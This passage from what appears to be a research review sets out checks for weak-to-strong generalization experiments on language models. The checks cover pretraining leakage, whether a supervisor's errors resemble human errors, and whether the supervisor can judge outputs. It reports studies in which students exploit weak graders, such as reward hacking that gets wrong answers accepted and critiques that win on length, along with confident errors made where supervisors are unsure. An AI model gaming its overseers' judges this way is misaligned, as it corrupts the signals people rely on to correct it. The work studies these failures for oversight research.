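Most weak-to-strong experiments on language models will fail this rule, because almost every language benchmark has answers that people wrote or checked, and people have discussed similar questions online. These experiments can still be informative. Leakage probably makes success easier, so if a method fails despite it, that is still evidence against the method. Leakage also matters less when comparing two training methods, provided that it helps both equally, though Burns and colleagues' conjecture about prompting is a reason to doubt that it always does.

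An experiment should pass if there is positive evidence that the pretraining data contained no examples of performance at the target level. It should partially pass if nobody knows, which is usual for models whose developers keep their data private. It should fail if its result depends on questions whose answers were in the student's pretraining data, or if it is presented as eliciting a latent ability that the data plainly demonstrated.

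### Ways to check, and what they cost

The easiest check is to test the student on material that appeared after its pretraining data ended. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) did this with GPT-4o on programming tasks. In Java, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its knowledge cutoff on the first attempt, but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in pretraining data, its success rate was low on both older and newer tasks. The drops in Java and Scala suggest that GPT-4o had seen some of the older tasks, although the newer ones may also have been harder.

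*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns of three problems with the date check: publication dates and cutoffs may be incomplete, a model's training data may include an earlier copy of a "new" text, and the test has to be replaced as newer models train on it. More importantly, a new question doesn't require a new level of performance. A programming puzzle from last month may need the same skill as thousands of older puzzles with published solutions. The date check removes memorized answers but leaves most of the leakage that Burns and colleagues worry about.

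Predicting events after the pretraining cutoff is a better use of the same idea. The pretraining data contain human forecasts of these events but not the outcomes, so a student could make more accurate forecasts than any it has read, and the outcomes later provide the ground truth. The experimenter has to wait for events to happen or use the limited number that fall between the cutoff and the present.

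Withholding the task from pretraining is much more thorough. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses filtered corpus training, in which researchers remove a grammatical construction from the training text and test how a model trained on the rest handles it. This is manageable for a grammatical construction, but removing every example of good medical advice from a web-sized dataset would be far harder, and a filter strict enough to do it might also remove most other text about medicine.

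Researchers can instead filter the pretraining data by date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers showed it a few Python functions and asked it to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. It solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

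Such a model would be close to ideal for a weak-to-strong experiment in one respect, because nobody in its data had ever written a program. But it programs so badly that the gap between supervisor and ceiling might be too small to measure. An experimenter could instead choose a task that draws more on what the model knows, such as judging inventions from after 1930.

This approach has considerable drawbacks. Pretraining the model took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The text came from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The filter also let some later material through, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The conversational version was also trained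 on the judgments of a modern Claude model, so an experimenter should start from the base version. Other date-limited models exist, including the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

None of these is a weak-to-strong study. Nobody appears to have published a weak-to-strong experiment in 2025 or 2026 that withheld the target task from a language model's pretraining. The DINO experiment from 2023, which used images, therefore remains the clearest test without leakage.

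Abilities that a model learned by reinforcement learning or self-play come closest to the superhuman case. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, starts from a random network and learns by playing against itself, not by copying people. According to *Chessformer* (2026), it plays these games by combining the network with a search through possible moves, which plays better than the network alone, and then trains the network on the games. A weak model could supervise the network by labeling positions for some concept, such as whether a king is in danger, and researchers could test whether the network applies the concept better than the weak model does.

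Generating the games takes by far the most compute, typically hundreds of network evaluations per position. *Chessformer* avoids this step by training new networks on games that Leela had already played. That would be a poor choice here because the new networks would learn directly from examples of very strong play. A chess network also doesn't understand language, so the result may not carry over to models that do.

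With language models, it is harder to establish that reinforcement learning created an ability. *Spurious Rewards* found that even random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, can raise a model's score substantially. The experimenter would need to show that the model could not do the task before reinforcement learning, even with many attempts and a good prompt.

Finally, an experimenter can use a student whose pretraining data are public, such as Pythia or OLMo, and search the data for the passages closest to a random sample of test questions. A judge would then grade any answers in those passages by the same standard as the student's answers. This gives a direct estimate of the best performance in the data. If none of 200 sampled questions has a match, the true proportion with matches could still be as high as about 1.5%.

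Searching the pretraining data costs less than pretraining a new model, but it restricts the choice of student to open models, which are usually weaker than the best closed ones. An exact-text search also misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues more broadly that this looser kind of overlap undermines the conclusions drawn from benchmarks. Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence against leakage than finding the answers is for it.

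## Checking that the supervisor's errors resemble human errors

A student can outperform its supervisor simply because the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. If a small model errs in ways that the student cannot predict, the student fits the labels best by giving correct answers. A future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may predict human mistakes very well, and could then fit human labels best by giving the answers people would give. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and think it may inflate today's results. The earlier checks do not detect it because they do not cover the kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes.

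EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, describes training as a competition between two explanations of the labels. Either they are the correct answers with some noise, or they are whatever the supervisor would say. The second explanation fits the data better, but the student starts with a strong bias towards the first.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, so correct answers match 70% of its labels, and the student could match 80% by predicting the supervisor instead. Each label then favours the second explanation, on average, by

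$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - (0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.11$$

If the student starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the first explanation (ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8), it reaches even odds after about 125 labels. If it could predict only 71% of the labels, it would need about 1,600. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows that the number of labels needed can depend heavily on whether the mistakes are predictable.

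### How much students copied

The high agreement that Burns and colleagues found under plain fine-tuning, often above the supervisor's own accuracy, appeared on all three kinds of task and at every model size. On yes-or-no questions, a reader can work out what share of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats from three published scores:

$$\text{share repeated} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{student accuracy}}{2\,(1 - \text{supervisor accuracy})}$$

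Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 75% accurate, and they agree on 80% of questions. The student then repeats about 58% of the supervisor's mistakes. It may not have copied all of them, since both models can get a hard question wrong independently. The ceiling model never saw the supervisor's labels, so its error rate on the questions the supervisor got wrong provides a baseline. If that rate is 25%, copying accounts for roughly 33 of the 58 percentage points.

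Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels. Larger students may have repeated fewer partly because they know more of the answers. The trend may not extend to a superhuman student supervised by people, since it will probably have had far more practice at predicting its supervisors.

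The students also learned some of the mistakes quickly. On reward modelling with much weaker supervisors, the students' accuracy often began to fall well before they had gone through the training data once. Since they had not yet seen any example twice, they were learning a pattern in the supervisors' errors that carried over to the test questions, rather than memorizing examples.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports similar overfitting in mathematics, and that filtering out the wrong labels can leave a worse set of questions. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. A problem that would appear with more labels may therefore not show up in a short training run, so experimenters should report how accuracy changes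 as the number of labels grows.

### The confidence loss

The added loss term that raised Burns and colleagues' median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% was meant to reduce this copying. The full loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here *f* is the probability the student gives to "yes", *f*<sub>w</sub> is the supervisor's probability, and *f̂* is *f* rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target.

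Suppose the student puts the chance of "yes" at 80% and the supervisor puts it at 20%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8, so the student stays where it is. A student at 55% would have the same target, so it would become more confident in its disagreement. Because α starts at zero, the student has some time to learn the task from the labels before its own answers count for much.

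The loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on yes-or-no questions means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

However, the loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, so if a superhuman student leans towards what people would say, the loss will reinforce that. Burns and colleagues saw a warning sign of this risk when they included the supervisor's verdict in every question. The loss helped on several tasks, but average PGR was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original questions.

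EleutherAI tried the loss with Llama 3 8B as the student and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. The loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about this size. EleutherAI's other attempts to rely more on the student's own knowledge, such as dropping the labels that differed most from a probe's predictions, did not consistently help either.

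### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested directly whether the kind of mistake matters. They trained linear classifiers on one model's internal features for the SciQ science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor.

They then replaced these labels with correct ones flipped at random, keeping the accuracy the same, and the student did much better than its labels. In a third version, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student removed the noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, ending up close to the original supervisor.

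Random errors cancel out because no rule predicts them. If 30 of 100 similar questions have wrong labels at random, the best simple rule still answers all 100 correctly. If the wrong labels are instead on the 30 longest questions, a student can fit every label by learning to answer long questions incorrectly.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned students on labels with several kinds of artificial error, again at equal accuracy. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a model trained on correct labels was least confident or most confidently right. PGR varied enormously with the kind of error. Students overfitted much faster to errors on the longest questions than to a real weak model's errors, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. An experimenter could therefore get a high PGR by choosing convenient errors.

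Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain this mathematically for students that learn by linear methods. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on which of these two parts is larger. They also prove that unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which case applies. Experimenters can find out because they have the correct answers, which people overseeing a superhuman model would not have.

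A more natural kind of systematic error comes from misleading cues. A model that has seen cows mostly in pastures may rely on the grass to recognize them, and then fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors with this flaw. In their mathematical model, the student always outperforms its supervisor, given enough weak labels, if unusual cases are as common in the data the supervisor labels as in the data it was trained on. If they are not, the student may fail to outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on image benchmarks supported this. People supervising a superhuman model will probably face such a mismatch, because they will have learned to judge from ordinary work.

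### Harder datasets

Common benchmarks leave out much of what could mislead a student model. Benchmark designers choose questions with definite answers, researchers often balance the number of right and wrong answers, and usually no other feature of the data stands out more than correctness. Preparing data this way requires knowing the answers, so nobody could do it for a task beyond human judgment.

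In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these conveniences. They used Llama 3.1 models to test unsupervised methods, which use no correct labels; easy-to-hard methods, which use correct labels for an easier task; and combinations of the two. None of the methods was reliable on any of the three challenges.

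**Features more prominent than truth.** In one dataset, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing a solution's punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

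In the test with unbalanced training data, the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only one method, an easy-to-hard probe, scored above 0.75. The probe had learned from comparisons of numbers, so it never used the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

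Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On mathematics problems, two unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every one was right. On the command data, performance was already low with balanced training. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, attributes this partly to features such as answer length.

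**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means the method treated both kinds of item alike. Except for the ceilings, which used correct labels, every method scored below 60%. One method marked all the liberal opinions as correct.

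If anything, these results overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform, because Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which side of each probe meant "true".

The study did not test weak supervisors or fine-tuning, so it does not show that weak-to-strong training would fail on the same data. A supervisor's labels might train the student not to follow the professor's opinion. But if the supervisors were people who trusted the professor, their labels would favour the same wrong answers as the prominent feature, and both would push the student toward the mistake. The datasets are public, so an experimenter could add weak supervisors to test this.

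### Mistakes where the supervisor is ignorant

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether students make errors mainly where their supervisors cannot notice them. They used a weak model's labels to train students to prefer harmless responses, with and without a second training signal that conflicted with this goal. Their "deception score" is based on the questions that a student got right without the conflicting signal but wrong with it. It is the share of these questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels was confident of the right answer but the weak supervisor was not.

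On reward modelling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, with some above 0.5, and they rose with the capability gap. The same pattern held when the students learned directly from the supervisor's preferences, without a reward model. In that setting, the scores were somewhat lower when the supervisor trained an intermediate model, which then trained the student.

"Deception" is a strong word for this result. The supervisor's labels give the least guidance on questions it is unsure about, so a competing signal could outweigh them there without the student hiding anything. Yang and colleagues found that training only on correct, confident labels did not help. That finding also fits the simpler explanation, since such training gives the student even less guidance on those questions.

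A more recent study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), does not rely on a conflicting goal. It measured the share of the student's errors in which the student was confidently wrong while the supervisor was close to undecided, comparing four combinations of supervised and reinforcement learning on two preference datasets. Of the quantities examined, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with such errors, so it might serve as a warning sign. These errors matter for oversight because an unsure supervisor may well accept a confident answer, though again, a confident mistake is not evidence of an intention to deceive.

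### Can models predict human mistakes?

The evidence so far suggests that strong models can reproduce a human mistake if someone describes it to them. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about short Python programs and asked them to answer as a beginner with a named misconception would. Claude Opus 5 chose the expected wrong answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, compared with 38.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But half the questions were true-or-false, so on those the model only had to choose the wrong answer.

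Working out an unstated misconception seems harder. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters played a student who had given a wrong answer, without being told the misconception behind it. The models abandoned the wrong answer about equally often whatever feedback the teacher gave, whereas a real student should respond mainly to feedback that addresses the misconception. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) also found that language models were much worse at simulating human errors than at reasoning correctly, but that training improved their simulations. This improvement matters most here, because a model trained on human labels would get a great deal of practice at simulating human errors.

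### How to test an experiment

An experimenter can check the supervisor's errors in four ways, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Measure copying.** Take the questions that the supervisor gets wrong and compare how often the student and the ceiling model make the same mistake. Repeat this at several points in training.
2. **Ask the student to predict the supervisor.** Train a separate copy of the student to predict the supervisor's labels on new questions, and another copy to predict human labels of similar accuracy. Suppose both sets of labels are 70% accurate, and the copies predict 72% of the supervisor's and 85% of the people's. The supervisor's mistakes are then much harder to copy than human ones, and the experiment is too easy.
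3. **Add known human errors.** Change the supervisor's labels so that they favour, for example, answers that an authority endorses. Correct an equal number of its other mistakes to keep the accuracy the same. If PGR collapses, the original result depended on convenient errors.
4. **Use human supervisors.** Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results look similar.

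Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used both small models and humans as supervisors. With small models supervising, students trained on flawed example answers did better than the examples but still copied some of the errors. Further training on unreliable comparisons between responses brought little or no improvement. Using the comparisons to replace bad examples with the student's own answers worked better. Ye and colleagues then hired people to write and compare answers under time limits, with a 70-billion-parameter student, and replacing bad examples again worked better than training on the comparisons.

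This is encouraging, because the experiments with small models correctly predicted which method would work better with people. But it is one comparison on one kind of task, and people in a hurry make different mistakes from people who cannot understand what they are judging. A better human test would give people enough time to judge material beyond their expertise.

An experiment passes this check if suitable people did the supervising, or if the student outperforms its supervisor even though it can predict the supervisor's mistakes about as well as it can predict human mistakes. It passes partially if the supervisor's mistakes are systematic but nobody has compared them with human mistakes. It fails if the mistakes are random, or if the student's gain disappears when human-like mistakes replace the supervisor's at the same accuracy. Burns and colleagues' main language experiments pass partially,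 because they measured how much students copied small-model supervisors but not human ones.

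## Checking that the supervisor cannot judge the outputs

Many people who could never write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. Ordinary RLHF relies on this ability, and developers can train a model on such people's preferences until it writes better than any of them. Superhuman oversight is harder because people can't reliably tell which output is better. An experiment doesn't reproduce that difficulty just because the supervisor is worse than the student at the task.

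### Producing and evaluating

Ansh sorts tasks into those that people can do, those whose results they can evaluate but not produce, and those where they can do neither. Most people can add up a restaurant bill. They can't design a comfortable chair, but they can tell whether one is comfortable by sitting in it. They can't write a million lines of secure code or tell whether someone else's million lines contain a backdoor. Only the third kind of task calls for superhuman oversight. Bowman and colleagues apply the same criterion to sandwiching, requiring that the non-experts can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model doing it.

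Suppose a small model writes short stories that readers rate 3 out of 10 on average, while a larger model's stories average 6. When the small model compares two of the larger model's stories, it picks the one readers prefer 90% of the time. If researchers train the larger model on these preferences and its average rises to 7, they have repeated ordinary RLHF with a competent rater, because the training used only the small model's judgments, which were good despite its poor writing.

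Evidence that a supervisor is weak often shows only how well it solves problems itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to grade a larger Gemini model's mathematics solutions. To confirm that the grader was weaker, they had it attempt the problems, and it solved 66.7% of the validation set. The larger model started slightly below this level and soon passed it. They also tracked how well the grader's verdicts matched the correct answers, which is the measurement relevant to oversight.

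When the outputs are stories, programs or images, an experimenter has to measure the supervisor's ability to judge them separately from its ability to produce them. This distinction mostly disappears when the supervisor assigns fixed labels, because its task is already to judge.

### Splitting the test set by the supervisor's reliability

The check has four steps:

1. The student writes several outputs for each test prompt, and a trusted judge finds pairs in which one output is clearly better.
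2. The supervisor compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers record how often it picks the better output.
3. The researchers sort the prompts into groups, such as topics, that they chose beforehand, and calculate the supervisor's accuracy in each.
4. Using fresh outputs, they compare the student before and after weak supervision, separately for the groups where the supervisor is reliable and those where it is near chance.

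The first step requires a clear difference in quality between the outputs, because nobody can pick the better of two equally good ones. Grouping prompts is necessary because a single prompt provides too little data. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons and 2.5 with 400.

In the following invented example, the last six columns show the percentage of acceptable outputs and the two measures of improvement.

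| Prompts | Supervisor's accuracy at comparing outputs | Supervisor | Starting student | After supervision | Ceiling | PGR | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 it can judge | 85% | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 400 it cannot judge | 51% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All 1,000 | 71% | 38 | 52 | 64 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The student improved by 12 points overall and beat its supervisor. The entire gain came from prompts where the supervisor could tell good outputs from bad ones. On the other 400 prompts, the student did not improve, despite a PGR of 0.40.

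On prompts where the supervisor is right only half the time, its labels carry no information about which output is better. Any gain on those prompts has to come from what the student learned on other prompts, which is the kind of generalization Burns and colleagues hope for. A supervisor that was at chance on every prompt couldn't teach the student the task, so an experiment needs some prompts that the supervisor can judge and some that it can't.

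An accuracy of 50% can also hide systematic errors. A supervisor that is right on 80% of one half of a group and 20% of the other averages 50%, but it systematically favors bad outputs in the second half. Researchers should check for such patterns before describing the supervisor as merely ignorant.

Osooli and colleagues' measure of confident student errors comes close to this split, because it picks out cases where the supervisor is nearly undecided. But it relies on the supervisor's confidence, and a supervisor can be confidently wrong. It also counts only the student's errors, so it doesn't show whether the student improved on those cases.

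If a method gives the supervisor help, such as another model's critiques, the researchers should measure the supervisor's accuracy with that help. A supervisor whose accuracy rises from 51% to 85% can judge the outputs. That would be a success for scalable oversight, but it would not show that a student can generalize beyond what its supervisor can judge.

### Easy puzzles and hard puzzles

An experiment on chess puzzles shows how an average can hide the failure that matters. Each puzzle on the website Lichess has an Elo rating based on how people do on it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles, with maximum ratings ranging from 800 to 1300, and then tested them on all puzzles and on hard ones rated at least 2000. The training labels were correct, unlike those in their weakly supervised chess experiment. The setup therefore represents people who train a model only on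 what they can judge.

Averaged across all the test puzzles, the models generally did better with fine-tuning than without it, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or below. The benefit extended well beyond the training range, often to ratings of 1500 or more, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about the same as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that training on easy puzzles had worked.

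Other evidence on training with easy examples is mixed. Hase and colleagues recovered most of the gap on hard questions, but they could not rule out that their models had seen those questions in pretraining. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues used results from thousands of language models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The benefit shrank as the test questions got further in difficulty from the training level, sometimes until the model did worse than with no fine-tuning.

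The ability to evaluate solutions may carry over to hard problems better than the ability to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to rerank or reinforce solutions to harder ones. Human supervision on only the three easiest of five levels could produce better results than two standard methods that used answers from all five. This is encouraging for plans to train an evaluator on problems people can judge, though the supervision was again reliable.

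Estimates of difficulty are a poor substitute for measuring the supervisor directly. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated weakly or not at all with how hard the questions were for language models. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, and it tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may make them easier for small models. A group of prompts that looks hard may therefore contain many that the supervisor can judge well.

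### Choosing a judge for open-ended outputs

The split requires a judge that is accurate on the outputs where the supervisor is guessing. The judge should be more reliable than the student, or it may miss the student's improvements or count convincing errors as improvements. It should also be independent of the supervisor and the training signal, since a student trained to score well with one model will tend to do so whether or not its outputs improve.

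Random mistakes by a judge need not distort PGR much. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, regardless of which model wrote them. A model whose true score is *s* appears to score 0.1 + 0.8*s*. The numerator and denominator of PGR are both multiplied by 0.8, so the ratio stays the same, although sampling noise grows relative to the gap.

Mistakes that favour one model do change PGR. Suppose the true scores are 40 for the supervisor, 50 for the student and 80 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.25. If the judge also accepts 30% of the student's bad outputs because they are fluent, the student appears to score 65 and PGR rises to 0.63.

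| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Applies the same rule to every model | Needs an answer or property that a program can check |
| Human experts | Can assess qualities that no program measures | Expensive, and can still disagree or miss errors |
| Another model | Cheap enough to score every output | Has biases that training can exploit |

Scoring programs also make mistakes, and these can be concentrated in particular pairings of models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, scored mathematics solutions with a program that extracted the final number. A manual check of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong found that it had misread 17, and 12 of those came from a single pairing of models. A program that compares final answers will also accept a correct number reached through bad reasoning.

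Human experts are the natural judges for stories, medical advice or research plans. They should stay out of the experiment until the final evaluation and should not know which model wrote each output. If even the experts can't tell which output is better, the researchers have no ground truth and should use another task.

Model judges need the most checking. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists other known biases, including favouring answers in a certain position, favouring majority opinions, and overlooking faulty reasoning when the final result is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that judges may reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Models that judge images and text together have some of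 the same problems, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that they tended to favour their own outputs.

Length alone can create an apparent gain. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and training has made the student's answers longer than before in 90% of comparisons, the trained student wins 58% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) with no improvement in quality. Researchers can test for this by comparing answers of similar length, or by adding filler to an answer and checking whether its score rises. They should also swap the order of the answers and compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of experts.

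A second judge can help reveal exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored outputs every 20 training steps with both the model that supplied the reward and a stronger model from another family. If the first model's scores rise much faster than the second's, the student is probably learning to satisfy the first model's preferences. Constant leniency in either model would not widen the gap. But the stronger model can also be wrong, and if both models overrate long answers, comparing their scores won't reveal the problem.

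### Defining a ceiling without a single correct answer

A short story has no correct label, so researchers who want a ceiling might train the student on one expert's stories, on experts' preferences between the student's own stories, or on an expert's revisions of the student's drafts. These would give three different ceilings, and a student could surpass the first by writing better than that expert.

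Bowman and colleagues' full sandwiching design compares the model with one that experts have supervised carefully. They acknowledge that replacing the experts with an answer key makes it harder to measure the best performance an expert could have obtained. For open-ended outputs, a reasonable ceiling is the same student trained by the same method on expert preferences instead of the supervisor's. Researchers should describe this ceiling as a reference point, not as the student's limit. They should not train the ceiling model on the evaluation judge's preferences, because it might then learn to exploit the judge.

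PGR also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the supervisor wins 50% of comparisons against a fixed set of reference stories, the student wins 80% and the ceiling wins 98%. PGR calculated from the win rates is 30/48, or 0.63. Chess-style ratings would instead use the log odds of winning, which are 0, 1.39 and 3.89, giving a PGR of 0.36. Neither scale is wrong, so a paper should report the original scores and treat PGR as secondary.

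### Training a generator against the signal

So far the student's outputs have been fixed while someone judged them. In RLHF, the generator keeps changing in response to the reward, which can make a previously accurate reward model unreliable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs has a flaw that makes the reward model rate it above everything else. This would barely change the reward model's measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs would have the flaw about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then make such outputs more common. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the term reward overoptimization for the general problem that optimizing a learned reward too strongly eventually harms the real objective.

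Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels and measured their accuracy on existing comparisons, but did not use the reward models to train a generator. They listed that step as future work, and several later papers have tested parts of it.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tested weakly supervised reward models on datasets other than the one they had trained on. With plain fine-tuning, the models fell short of the ceiling by an average of 1.0 percentage point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on the others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, because models trained on correct labels also transferred poorly. A generator in training may also produce outputs unfamiliar to the reward model, which may then judge them less accurately. But Le and colleagues tried only choosing the best of four candidate responses, and left reinforcement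 learning to future work.

Osooli and colleagues trained strong models by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to weak labels. They measured the share of the strong models' errors that were made confidently on examples where the weak supervisor was unsure. With the same dataset and the same kind of supervisor, this share was higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning in all four comparisons. In the most extreme case, it was 0.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. However, they scored the strong models on existing pairs of responses, so the result doesn't show whether the models' own outputs got worse.

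Wang scored newly generated outputs. Small Qwen2.5 models learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems using rewards from a frozen grader, which saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a student with half a billion parameters before training and after 150 steps. In the last column, the second figure covers steps 101 to 150.

| Grader | Test problems solved | Test answers accepted by the grader | Wrong answers accepted |
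|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

At the start, the 7-billion-parameter grader would have scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 88% of the time. By the end, it was accepting almost half of the wrong answers. One wrong answer it accepted from a larger student was correct at every step except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

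Wang also repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter student improved by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller student showed no detectable gain. The flat 33% in the table therefore isn't evidence against the largest grader, but the falls under the smaller graders are much stronger evidence against those graders. Almost all the graders were at least as large as the students, so a reward signal can fail under optimization even when it doesn't come from a weaker model.

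Kenton and colleagues' experiment is closer to superhuman oversight, because their student overtook its grader. Under plain reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising while the student's accuracy eventually fell and the grader's verdicts became less reliable. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the student was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers then trained the student to also act as a critic that argued against its own solutions. This kept the grader reliable for much longer and raised the peak to 74.7%. They describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, which they measured from the plain method's peak to the 77.3% score. PGR is instead measured from the supervisor's score.

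The critic's arguments were subject to limits of up to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time by exploiting the grader's preference for length. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) defines one measure for comparing such methods, the agent score difference, which measures how far a method favours truth-telling over deception.

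These two experiments still don't answer Burns and colleagues' question, because the grader supplied the reward directly. In their proposal, a strong reward model would first learn from the weak supervisor's labels and might generalize beyond them, which could make it harder to exploit. A full test would train such a reward model, confirm that it has a high PGR on existing comparisons, train a generator against it, and score the generator's new outputs against ground truth. No published experiment appears to have included all of these steps.

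An experimenter who trains a generator should measure how reliably the supervisor judges the generator's outputs both before and after training, because the supervisor may be able to judge the early outputs but not the later ones. The experimenter should also report the score at a training length fixed in advance, rather than the peak score.

An experiment passes this check if a reliable, independent judge finds that the student clearly improves where the supervisor's comparisons are near chance. If the student is a generator trained against the signal, its final outputs must also improve. The experiment partially passes if researchers showed only that the supervisor does the task worse than the student, or if they tested a reward model only on existing comparisons. It fails if the student improves only on outputs the supervisor could judge, or if the gain disappears when measured by an independent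 judge instead of the training signal.

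## The criteria applied to papers that train a student on weak outputs

In most of the papers below, a student trained on a weaker model's outputs produces a chess move, a structured record or a whole chat response. None of the papers passes all six checks. Many verdicts are partial passes because nobody took the measurement the check requires, so a follow-up experiment could turn them into passes or failures.

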